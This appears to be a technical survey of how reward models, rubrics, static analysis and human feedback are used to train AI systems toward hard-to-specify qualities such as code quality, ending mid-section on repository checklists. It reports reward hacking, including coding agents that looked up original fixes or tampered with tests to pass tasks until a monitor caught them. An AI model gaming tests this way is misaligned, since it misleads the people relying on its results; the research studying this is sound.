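# Reward Models for Subjective Judgments: Training Toward Qualities That Are Hard to Specify

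## Why judgments of quality need stand-in measures

Reward modelling scores an AI system's outputs with a number so that training can increase that number. A sum with a known answer is easy to score. But much of what people want from a language model has no answer key, such as code that other engineers can maintain, prose worth reading, or a web page that looks right. In such cases, the *target quality* is what people care about, and a *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it that developers use to score outputs. Developers have to find out whether a higher proxy score brings more of the target quality.

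Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to merge. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares two versions of a function for stdlib-js, a large open-source JavaScript library. The function cuts a piece out of a string without splitting a multi-part emoji. A human contributor wrote one version and an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the other. Both pass the same 26 tests, but the agent's code is longer, ignores a helper function (numGraphemeClusters) already in the library, and repeats type checks unnecessarily. The agent's patch (its proposed change to the library) also fell short on tests and documentation. METR's reviewers would not have merged it as it stood, and guessed that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. They reviewed 15 agent patches by hand. Four had passed all the human-written tests, but none of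 the 15 was fit to merge.

That is a tiny sample, so METR (2026) later had four maintainers of three well-known Python projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some of the rejected patches had real bugs that the tests missed, while others worked but were badly written. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each agent had one attempt with no feedback, so the rejection rate for current systems may be higher or lower.

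### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* (the model in training) produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. In the group-relative methods now common for language models, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The algorithm uses no other information about an answer's quality. If both versions of the string function receive a reward of 1 for passing the tests, the update favours neither. A reviewer's remark about the ignored helper can affect training only after somebody turns it into a difference between the two rewards.

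A *verifiable reward* is one that a mechanical check computes, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer. Such rewards are fast and inexpensive to compute and have driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, but they are still proxies. *SWE-sweep* (2026), which screens bug-fixing tasks for AI agents, gives examples of tests that would fail a good fix. One requires the exact wording of an error message, and another imports a helper that the original author introduced. OpenAI explains that contributors write such tests to validate one specific change, not to set a general standard. A test suite can therefore pass a clumsy patch and fail a good one that takes a different approach.

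When no mechanical check exists, developers can use human judgments to train a *reward model*, which scores another model's outputs. They then train the second model to earn higher scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for language models. Hired labellers chose the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

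The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write it in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / β))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, and β sets how erratic people's choices are. When β is 1, the predicted chance that A wins is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 95% if it leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and they used the average score of the human-written summaries.

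A *model judge* is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. Its instructions are written in plain language, so it needs no preference data of its own. Developers can use its judgments directly as rewards.

### What a bare verdict leaves out

"B is better" and "reject" are bare verdicts, and they make a poor training signal.

Judgments of quality need stand-in measures partly because they are expensive to collect. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The training set took thousands of labeller hours, and researchers spent a good deal of time instructing the labellers and checking their work. Each summary was under 48 tokens, or a few dozen words. Reviewing a patch to a large software library takes longer and requires people with scarcer skills.

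The verdicts are also noisy. The researchers on that project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. When METR's maintainers re-reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Yet they rated those patches, on average, about 90% of the way to being mergeable. So they largely agreed that the work was close to good enough but disagreed about whether it passed, which is all that a yes-or-no verdict records.

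A reward model trained on such choices also learns preferences that have little to do with quality. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries and checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) collects other biases from the literature on reward models and model judges: toward confident-sounding answers, long answers, style over content, and answers in a particular position.

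Part of the difficulty is that judgments come without reasons. The two string functions differ in length, use of the helper, type checks and layout. A rejection doesn't show which of these differences mattered, so the reward model has to infer that from thousands of other cases. If good answers in the data also tend to be long, the model can fit the judgments by rewarding length. Asking a judge to write out its reasons doesn't fully solve the problem, because its verdict may not follow from them. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on patches that look plausible but are wrong. Anthropic's Haiku model, at its high effort setting, accepted 28 of them, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Perhaps it considered the broken behaviour to be outside what the issue asked for. A reward computed from the verdict would still have given these patches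 full credit.

Preference-trained reward models have handled some subjective tasks well for years. Summarization has no answer key, yet labellers preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, was preferred 43% of the time. On news articles, which the reward model had never trained on, its larger version matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers matched each other (66.9%).

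But these figures describe a general taste, averaged over many raters and prompts. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, called the typical reward model "just a vibe check" that gives high scores to the kinds of answer raters tend to like. That is adequate for a Reddit summary but much less useful for the string function, where the complaint was that the library already had this helper. A reward model can't detect that unless the library's code is included in its input. Karpathy also said that training cannot run for long before the policy learns to game the score, which can happen even if the reward model agrees with people on ordinary outputs.

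### Scoring against a rubric

One answer to the missing reasons is to write them down beforehand. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, and a model judge checks an output against each of them. When somebody writes the list for the particular task it is an *in-context proxy*; the author is usually a language model that has read the prompt, the code repository or some sample outputs. Criteria with positive weights describe things the output should have, and criteria with negative weights describe things it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

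reward = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

which always lies between 0 and 1. Here is an invented rubric for the string function, with weights 3, 2, 1 and −2. Each cell holds the points earned.

| Criterion | Weight | Agent's patch | Same patch without the type checks | Human's patch | Tidy patch that cuts strings wrongly |
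|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the right piece of the string | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the library's existing helper | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Returns an empty string for empty input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats type checks needlessly | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward | | 4/8 | 6/8 | 8/8 | 5/8 |

The tests gave the agent's patch and the human's patch the same reward. The rubric gives the agent's patch 4/8 and the human's 8/8, and removing the type checks alone raises the agent's score to 6/8, so the policy now has differences in reward to learn from.

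In the last column, a patch that does not work outscores one that does, because three easy criteria add up to more than the patch lost by failing the important one. An empty patch would score 2/8 for containing no type checks. Another common formula, set out in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), subtracts penalties instead of rewarding their absence, divides by the positive weights only, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The empty patch then scores 0, but the broken one still beats the agent's working one, by 3/6 to 2/6. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses this with gating, which sets the whole reward to zero if the output fails any criterion marked essential.

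Gating does not address faults that nobody listed. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) points out that it is easier to list what a good answer must include than the ways it can go wrong, so rubrics tend to have many items to include and few to avoid. Under such a rubric, an extra sentence can raise the score and almost never lowers it, so answers become padded. The paper's remedy is to have the judge increase the weight of the few "avoid" items until violating one lowers the score by at least as much as padding could raise it.

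All this assumes that someone can state the quality as criteria, which is a separate matter from whether a judge applies them correctly. In 2025, METR's reviewers had a checklist covering function, tests, documentation and formatting, but they still wanted a fifth entry for code that was verbose, brittle, hard to read, or otherwise unfit to merge. The alternative is *holistic judgment*, a verdict on the whole output without a rubric. It can account for faults nobody thought to list, but it has all the drawbacks of the bare verdict.

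### What selection does to a proxy

Suppose the proxy is decent: right on average, with some random error. Picking the outputs that score highest will still disappoint, and the size of the disappointment is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let the proxy score be the true quality plus noise, with quality and noise independent, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then for outputs with proxy score P,

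expected quality = P × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(noise))

When quality and noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so an output that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. If the noise has three times the variance of the quality, the expected quality is 0.5. Outputs rank highest partly because they are good and partly because noise raised their scores, which does not make them better in use.

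*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a slightly more general form of this calculation and concludes that if independent noise were the only problem, harder selection would always raise true quality, though more slowly than it raised the proxy. In the paper's experiments, harder selection did not always raise true quality.

They needed a cheap stand-in for human opinion, so they appointed one large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Then they optimised against the small ones and watched the gold score. They did this by reinforcement learning and also by *best-of-N selection*, which means generating N outputs and keeping the one that scores highest, with no training at all. Both ways the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed the curve

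gold score = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from where it started, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β has nothing to do with the one in the Bradley-Terry formula). The gain peaks at d = α/2β and has vanished by d = α/β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they held out longer.

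Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The noise model doesn't capture this effect because its errors are the same size everywhere and unrelated to what the policy does. In practice, training shifts the policy toward outputs that score well, including those the reward model scores too highly. The result, in which the proxy score rises while the target quality stays flat or falls, is called *reward hacking*.

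The general idea is older than machine learning. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell made the same complaint about school tests in 1976. In text generation, researchers first ran into the problem with ROUGE and similar metrics, which count the words a text shares with a human-written reference. Gehrmann recounts that models trained to raise these scores produced text that scored well but was not fluent. Stiennon and colleagues then saw the problem in a learned reward model with real human judges, two years before Gao's experiments. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation the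 reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

More preference data increases the true reward a policy can reach, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the distance the policy may move, measured by KL divergence, or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested the effect of data by increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. This is 500 times as much labelling, but the square root of the logarithm grows only by a factor of about 1.4. Their measurements fit this curve very well and a straight line badly, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fit almost as well (it explained 99.0% of the variance, against 99.2%). The true reward here was again another reward model, so the constants shouldn't be taken as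 measurements of human judgment. In practice, the policy should be allowed to move further only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows, because moving beyond that risks optimising the proxy's errors.

Researchers use evaluation metrics to track a system's quality without training on them. Gehrmann argues that these metrics are the same kind of object as reward models, because both take a generated text and return a score for its quality. Yet fewer than a tenth of the citations in either field go to the other, and he uses two small experiments to show that researchers can miss better tools as a result. On a hard test of judging translations into Chinese, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. On translations from Chinese into English, however, the metric did much worse than GPT-4o, 59% to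 77%. On whether a summary is faithful to its article, a dedicated metric correlated with human ratings at 0.59, while no general-purpose model judge did better than 0.50. He still advises against merging the fields, citing Goodhart's law. A metric that nobody optimises against can show when a reward model has stopped tracking quality, but it loses that use once somebody trains on it.

### Three tests of whether the quality improved

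The *agreement test* measures how often the proxy and people rank outputs the same way, using outputs that weren't used to build the proxy. The result depends heavily on which model wrote the outputs. ROUGE agreed with Stiennon and colleagues' labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated human writing. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, or chance, while their reward model's was 62%. Agreeing with people on outputs from a model not yet trained with human feedback is therefore an easier test. Agreement among model judges is also no substitute for agreement with people. In Gehrmann's faithfulness experiment, two leading models gave the same answer 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, yet both models matched the human labels less well than the dedicated metric did.

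In the *holistic test*, run after training, judges who have not seen the rubric compare the trained policy's outputs with those of the model it started from and say which are better overall. This can reveal what the rubric left out. When Mahmoud and colleagues ran the test with model judges, the judges preferred the starting model, even though judges given the rubric preferred the trained one. The test cannot reveal a bias the judges share, such as a preference for long, polished answers, so it gives stronger evidence when the judges are experts in the subject or the comparison controls for length.

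The *outcome test* measures what happens when people use the output, such as whether maintainers merge a patch and whether somebody has to rewrite it six months later. It comes closest to the target quality, but it is the hardest test to run because outcomes arrive late and depend on much besides the output. METR's study was a partial version of this test. Its reviewers were maintainers, but they judged patches for old issues in a private copy of the code, and none of them had to maintain what they accepted.

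## Code quality scored by static analysis and by trained reward models

Programmers use "code quality" to cover several things that a test suite doesn't check. Code is readable if another programmer can work out what it does, and maintainable if they can change it later without breaking it. It should be secure and make efficient use of time and memory. It should also fit the surrounding codebase by using the project's existing helpers and following its conventions. A function can have some of these qualities and lack others. For example, it may be fast but unreadable, or clear but a duplicate of something in the next file.

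### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much the tests miss by having four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches. AI agents wrote the patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. The maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, after METR scaled both rates relative to those for human-written patches. Without the scaling, the gap was 35 points.

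Tests also sometimes fail good fixes, as OpenAI pointed out. METR checked this by showing the maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue, so on this benchmark the tests' main fault is that they pass bad patches.

For each rejection, the maintainer gave a main reason: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. How often each reason was given varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable patches hardly rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. A model can therefore get better at passing tests without getting much better at writing code that maintainers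 want. METR also estimates that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is weak evidence, because the difference isn't statistically significant when only the leading model of each period is counted.

The maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. In its smaller hand review of 2025, METR counted missing tests as a fault. All four patches that passed the human-written tests had too few tests of their own. Three had documentation problems, three had formatting or typing problems, and two were verbose, brittle or otherwise hard to work with. METR guessed that fixing each patch would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole job. The 11 patches that failed the tests had the same faults at similar rates. Four patches are far too few to establish a rate, but the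 pattern is consistent with passing the tests having little to do with the other qualities. If so, rewarding agents for passing tests does little to improve the rest.

### Measuring code without running it

*Static analysis* examines the text of a program without running it. It is fast, takes little compute, and gives the same answer every time, which makes it attractive as a reward. The best-known static measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a function, starting at 1 and adding 1 for each place where the program can branch. Here is a short Python function that picks the prime numbers out of a list.

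```
def primes(numbers):
    found = []
    for n in numbers:       # +1
        if is_prime(n):     # +1
            found.append(n)
    return found
```

The code's cyclomatic complexity is 3. Its loop may have no numbers to process, or it may process a number that isn't prime or one that is.

The count ignores much that matters to a reader. Renaming `numbers` and `found` to `a` and `b` would leave it at 3. Moving the `if` into a second function would give two functions that score 2 each, which looks like an improvement although the program makes as many decisions as before. The measure also treats all branches alike. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, compare a function like this one with a slot-machine function that chooses among three cases in a flat list. Without the starting 1, the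 prime function scores 2 and the slot machine 3, though a reader can take in a flat list of cases at a glance. Cognitive Complexity, a newer metric from SonarSource, reverses the order. It adds extra for nested branches and counts a list of cases only once, so the prime function scores 3 and the slot machine 1.

Researchers have tested whether code metrics predict how well programmers understand code, and the results are mostly discouraging. In the largest comparison, Simone Scalabrino and colleagues collected 444 evaluations from 63 developers and compared them with 121 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, code length, the readability of comments and the developer's experience. In their abstract, reproduced in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Three Papers on Readability* (2021), they call their finding that no metric captured understandability "a bold negative result". Combining metrics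 helped somewhat, but not enough for practical use. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the same data with different statistics and found that some features of the code had a small but significant correlation with understanding. They thought a useful combined metric might be possible with more data.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe other studies with equally mixed results. In one, cyclomatic complexity correlated with how well students could work out a program's output by hand, but not with how well they could explain in plain English what the program did. In a brain-imaging study, higher cyclomatic complexity was associated with *lower* concentration, although the sample was small and the researchers warned against relying on the result.

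A meta-analysis of ten studies, covering 427 code snippets and about 24,000 human evaluations, found that SonarSource's Cognitive Complexity metric correlated with how long people took to understand a snippet and how understandable they rated it. Results were mixed on whether people answered questions about the code correctly. The metric may therefore be better at finding code that feels hard to understand than code that people misunderstand. SonarSource's own earlier evidence was a 77% acceptance rate across 22 open-source projects, judged by whether teams fixed the code that the metric flagged. This shows that developers will act on the warnings, but not that the warnings are right.

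The metrics may be better than they look, and the problem may lie in the human data. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, argue that measurements of comprehension are inherently noisy and that this noise interferes with training models to predict them. They instead predict which of two snippets is easier to understand, the same kind of comparison used to train a Bradley-Terry reward model.

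### Training against static scores

All of those studies used code that nobody had optimised for the metric. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, did optimise for it. They built a Python library that runs existing tools (Pylint for style and structure, Radon for complexity, Bandit for security, MyPy for types) along with checks of their own. The faults come from an industry list that groups them under maintainability, security, reliability and performance. Each fault gets a severity, and the library adds them up:

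W = 0.5 × info + 1 × low + 2.5 × medium + 5 × high + 10 × critical

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

Here "low" stands for the number of low-severity faults, and so on. A program with no faults scores 1. One low-severity fault lowers the score to 0.5, one medium fault to 0.29 and one critical fault to 0.09. The first fault lowers the score the most, while going from nine low-severity faults to ten lowers it by less than 0.01. A policy that fixes half the faults in a very messy program therefore gains almost nothing. The formula also doesn't divide by length, so a longer program has more chances to lose points.

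The full reward was

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

where correctness is the share of tests passed. Taken as written, this allows clean code to beat working code. A program that fails every test but has no faults earns 0.7, while one that passes every test and has a single medium fault earns 0.64.

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known method that compares each answer's score with the average of its group. They used 200 Python problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the usual benchmark puzzles were too self-contained to reveal faults such as careless password handling. For comparison, they also trained the same three models without the quality term. The table gives scores on problems held out from training.

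| Model | Quality score, without → with quality reward | Correctness, without → with quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

The quality score rose in all three models, as expected, since it made up half the reward. OLMo, the smallest, lost more than a quarter of its correctness, so the paper's conclusion that correctness did not suffer is true only of the two larger models. It may have been easier for a weak model to learn to write clean code than to write code that works.

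Annotators whom the paper describes as experts then compared 159 pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which, and picked the one they thought was of higher quality. They chose the solution from the model trained with the quality reward 78.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This holistic comparison is good evidence that raising a static score can produce code that people like better, at least in short programs. Some of the preference may have been for code that worked, since the preferred model also passed more tests.

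In the paper's example of the difference, the quality-trained model drops an unused import, adds type hints and returns early when the input is empty. Most programmers would approve of these changes, and a reader can spot them in a few seconds. A linter (a program that flags suspicious or untidy code) is built to count most of them too. This is consistent with Scalabrino's negative result, because removing an unused import improves a snippet even if counting unused imports barely helps predict which of two ordinary snippets is easier to understand. Nobody in the experiment had to modify the code they chose, and none of it had to fit into a larger project.

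Static checks can also substitute for running the tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian et al., 2026) compares five rewards on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The format reward checks only whether code can be extracted from the answer. The syntax reward is 1 if the code is syntactically valid Python and 0 otherwise. The static-checking reward is Pylint's score out of 10, divided by 10. The remaining rewards measure similarity to a reference solution and the share of tests passed. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill it in over many steps.

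The table gives the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises.

| Model | Before training | Syntax reward | Static-checking reward | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 0.915 |
| Seed-Coder | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.848 |
| DiffuCoder | 0.652 | 0.494 | 0.677 | 0.591 |
| Dream-Coder | 0.701 | 0.665 | 0.738 | 0.683 |

Under the syntax reward, DiffuCoder's score fell from 0.652 to 0.494, or 26 fewer problems solved, and it also got worse on the other four benchmarks. Even a program that does nothing can parse, and once every answer in a group parses, the reward no longer distinguishes between them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking. They hypothesize that a diffusion model, whose output length is fixed, can respond to the reward only by changing individual tokens, while a left-to-right model can also change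 the length of its answer.

DiffuCoder seems to have been fragile under training in general, though. The test reward also lowered its HumanEval score, and adding the format and test rewards together lowered it to 0.476. The score recovered to 0.646 when the researchers introduced rewards for format, syntax, static checking and tests one after another, moving on only once the model did well enough on the current one. All the runs used one fixed random seed, and a difference of 0.03 on HumanEval is only five problems, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence.

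The static-checking reward did surprisingly well. Ouyang and colleagues judge it the better choice for three of the four models, and it cut training time by up to half for the left-to-right models because the generated programs did not have to be run. Pylint reports undefined names and unreachable code as well as style problems, so its score partly reflects whether a program works. The study shows that a linter can sometimes replace a test suite as the source of reward, but it measured only whether programs passed tests, not whether the code became more readable.

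### Reward models trained on merged changes

Static analysis tools find only the patterns that somebody has written a check for. A trained reward model might pick up on other qualities, but it needs examples of better and worse code, and good programmers are expensive to hire as labellers. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) instead takes its examples from past code changes on GitHub. If a programmer rewrites part of a file to make it more readable and the project merges the change, the new version can serve as the preferred answer and the old one as the rejected one.

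Most commits (recorded changes to a project) are unsuitable because they do several things at once or have no obvious purpose. The pipeline therefore starts with changes to a single file and uses small classifiers to find those that seem to improve one of five qualities: functional correctness, execution speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. It keeps changes that were merged into a reasonably active project and not later undone. It then uses agreement among several language models to confirm that each change had one clear purpose. Finally, a model writes an instruction that the code could answer, since a reward model takes a prompt as well as a response as input. The pairs cover C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby.

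This, together with pairs from programming contests and from deliberately damaged model answers, gave more than 350,000 code preferences. Paul and colleagues used them to train reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with the Bradley-Terry objective. Most training examples included a sentence naming the criterion to judge by, so the same model can score a program for either security or readability. Without those sentences, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on readability fell from 86% to 82%.

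They also built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs and ran existing reward models on it. The table shows how often some of these models scored the better version higher, where guessing would get 50%.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B (code only) | 74% | 58% | 40% | 46% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 89% | 61% | 66% | 66% | 73% |
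| Athene-RM-70B | 88% | 67% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77% | 80% | 87% | 79% | 88% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94% | 85% | 95% | 88% | 95% |

Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable beyond correctness. That description fits AceCodeRM, which does no better than guessing on readability and security, but it is too harsh for Athene, a general-purpose model that ranks three out of four readability pairs correctly. Reward models that write out a score in words did worst, and one with 72 billion parameters scored only 12% on readability. The paper attributes this to the coarseness of such scores. Presumably, two versions of a file often got the same score.

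Training a model to recognise correct code does not seem to make it good at judging subjective qualities such as readability. When Paul and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on correctness pairs alone, it scored 90% on correctness but only 62% on readability. Oddly, training on readability pairs alone gave just 71% on readability, compared with 86% for the model trained on everything.

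Themis had an advantage on this benchmark because much of its training data and much of the benchmark came from the same pipeline, although the training pairs came from different repositories and earlier dates. The readability dimension is also narrower than its name suggests, since 1,371 of its 1,499 pairs are commits that the language models had classed as style improvements. A merge shows that a project's maintainers accepted a change, not that anyone later found the code easier to work on.

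A more basic limit is that Themis, too, takes only an instruction and a piece of code as input, so it could not detect that the agent's string function for stdlib-js ignores a helper the library already has. Neither the five dimensions nor the list behind Robeyns and Aitchison's score includes fit with the codebase. Scoring that fit requires knowledge of the repository, for example through a checklist written for that project.

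Paul and colleagues tested the Themis reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that had been edited to fool a judge. The 32-billion-parameter model still chose correctly 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the language. The smallest model, which scored 77% on ordinary correctness pairs, dropped to between 50% and 53%, roughly chance. Accuracy on ordinary code was a poor guide to accuracy under attack. The researchers did not train a policy against Themis, and a policy in training can find attacks that aren't in any fixed test set. They also did not run this kind of test for readability.

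### Votes on running programs

People who ask a coding assistant for a game or a web page usually judge the result by running it. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a public site that collects such judgments. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the site runs both programs side by side. The user can try both and edit the code, then vote for one, call a tie or say that both are bad. In five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations from over 500 internet addresses. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes, leaving out conversations with only one exchange and those where no code had run.

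They then asked 15 language models to predict the votes, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as logs and screenshots. There were three possible answers, since the researchers merged "tie" with "both bad". Thirteen of the 15 models were more accurate with the results. GPT-4o went from 54.6% to 63.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 56.7% to 62.3%. The most accurate was an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which rose from 58.7% to 66.2% overall and from 56.4% to 76.5% on requests for diagrams. The two exceptions were both versions of InternVL3, and the larger one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

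Some improvement was to be expected, because the voters had seen the programs run and the judges in the first round had not. Even in the second round, the judges saw only a picture of the game's opening screen, while the voters could play it. The judges were also models from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the best judge still disagreed with the voters about a third of the time, which would make its scores a noisy reward.

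The votes also measure something different from what METR's maintainers looked at. A tidy program and a tangled one can produce the same diagram. Voters could add a separate opinion on maintainability, but they cast their overall vote just after watching the program work or fail. A reward model trained on these votes would learn a lot about whether programs do what users want, but probably not much about whether another engineer could take them over.

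### Learning from engineers' replies

An engineer who works with a coding assistant all day constantly judges it without filling in a form, by saying "No, revert it," repeating the same request in different words, or moving straight on to the next feature. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team (2026) collected judgments like these from senior software engineers at its own company during their ordinary work.

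The records cover 125,528 sessions. A language model, Qwen-Plus, processed them in rounds, each consisting of one user message and the assistant's full response. It labelled each user message as positive, neutral or negative about the preceding work. It had to quote the words that justified the label and choose neutral when in doubt. It also recorded whether each complaint was fair, since users sometimes object when the assistant did exactly what they asked. This gave 535,737 labelled rounds. Excluding the opening task descriptions, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users rarely praise correct work and instead move on to their next request. Complaints are the clearer signal, since Qwen-Plus was highly confident in 81.8% of the negative labels but only 18.7% of the neutral ones.

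The simplest use of the labels, training only on responses that nobody complained about, made the model worse. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, it solved 37.2% of tasks, while a model trained to imitate every response solved 41.8%. Keeping the responses with complaints but giving them a weight of 0.8 instead of 1 raised the figure to 44.4%. The responses that engineers complained about evidently still contained plenty of useful code.

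The team's preferred method, Span-KTO, adapts a technique that needs only a good or bad label for each response, not a pair to compare. This suits the data, because an engineer normally sees one answer. For each response with a positive or negative label, it computes

a = log(probability under the current policy / probability under the starting model) − z

where z is a running average of the same log ratio over recent responses. Training pushes *a* up for responses that drew approval and down for those that drew complaints. The policy simply imitates the neutral ones. The gain over plain imitation is that the policy actively moves away from bad responses, where reweighting can only make it copy them less.

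Span-KTO scored highest on all five of the team's benchmarks. It solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation, and 28.1% on an internal software engineering benchmark, compared with 14.8%. It scored 67.4% on a benchmark of following instructions in a code repository, but the simple reweighting scored 67.0%, so nearly all of that gain came from using the labels at all rather than from how Span-KTO uses them. On tasks that Span-KTO failed to solve, a model judge rated its efficiency 34.5% higher than that of plain imitation and its communication 26.5% higher.

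These measures mostly test whether the code works, and most of the replies are about that too. Among the negative replies, 56.6% were about errors in execution and 21.1% were about misunderstood requests. The results show that training on complaints can help a model solve more tasks. The Qwen team did not report whether the code was also easier to maintain, or whether the engineers had fewer complaints afterwards.

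The team argues against using the labels to train a reward model, even though such a model could score any number of new responses with very little compute. Users want very different things from a coding assistant and state only some of them, and a reward model compresses these wants into a single fixed function that loses much of the detail. As the policy gets stronger, it learns to exploit the difference between that function and what users want. The team prefers to deploy the model, collect users' replies to its current behavior, train on those replies, and repeat.

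Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models support the general worry, as does the Qwen team's experience with another fixed reward. When the team trained agents against test suites, some looked up the original fix online or tampered with the tests. Agents used such shortcuts to pass 28.57% of tasks across three SWE-bench variants, until the team added a filter for bad tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour, which cut the figure to 0.56%. But the team didn't train a reward model on the engineers' replies to compare with Span-KTO, so the argument remains untested for this kind of data.

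The method also relies on a proxy, since it uses Qwen-Plus's reading of a reply to infer what the engineer thought. This proxy is harder to exploit than a reward model because it labels only responses that already exist, so the policy can't test new ones on it during training. But every further round of improvement needs new conversations with engineers, which few organisations have on this scale. Engineers also reply within minutes of seeing the code, long before anyone has had to maintain it.

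## Checklists written after reading a code repository

A model can judge whether a patch fits its codebase by first reading the repository and writing a checklist for the issue. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) build an in-context proxy this way in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers.

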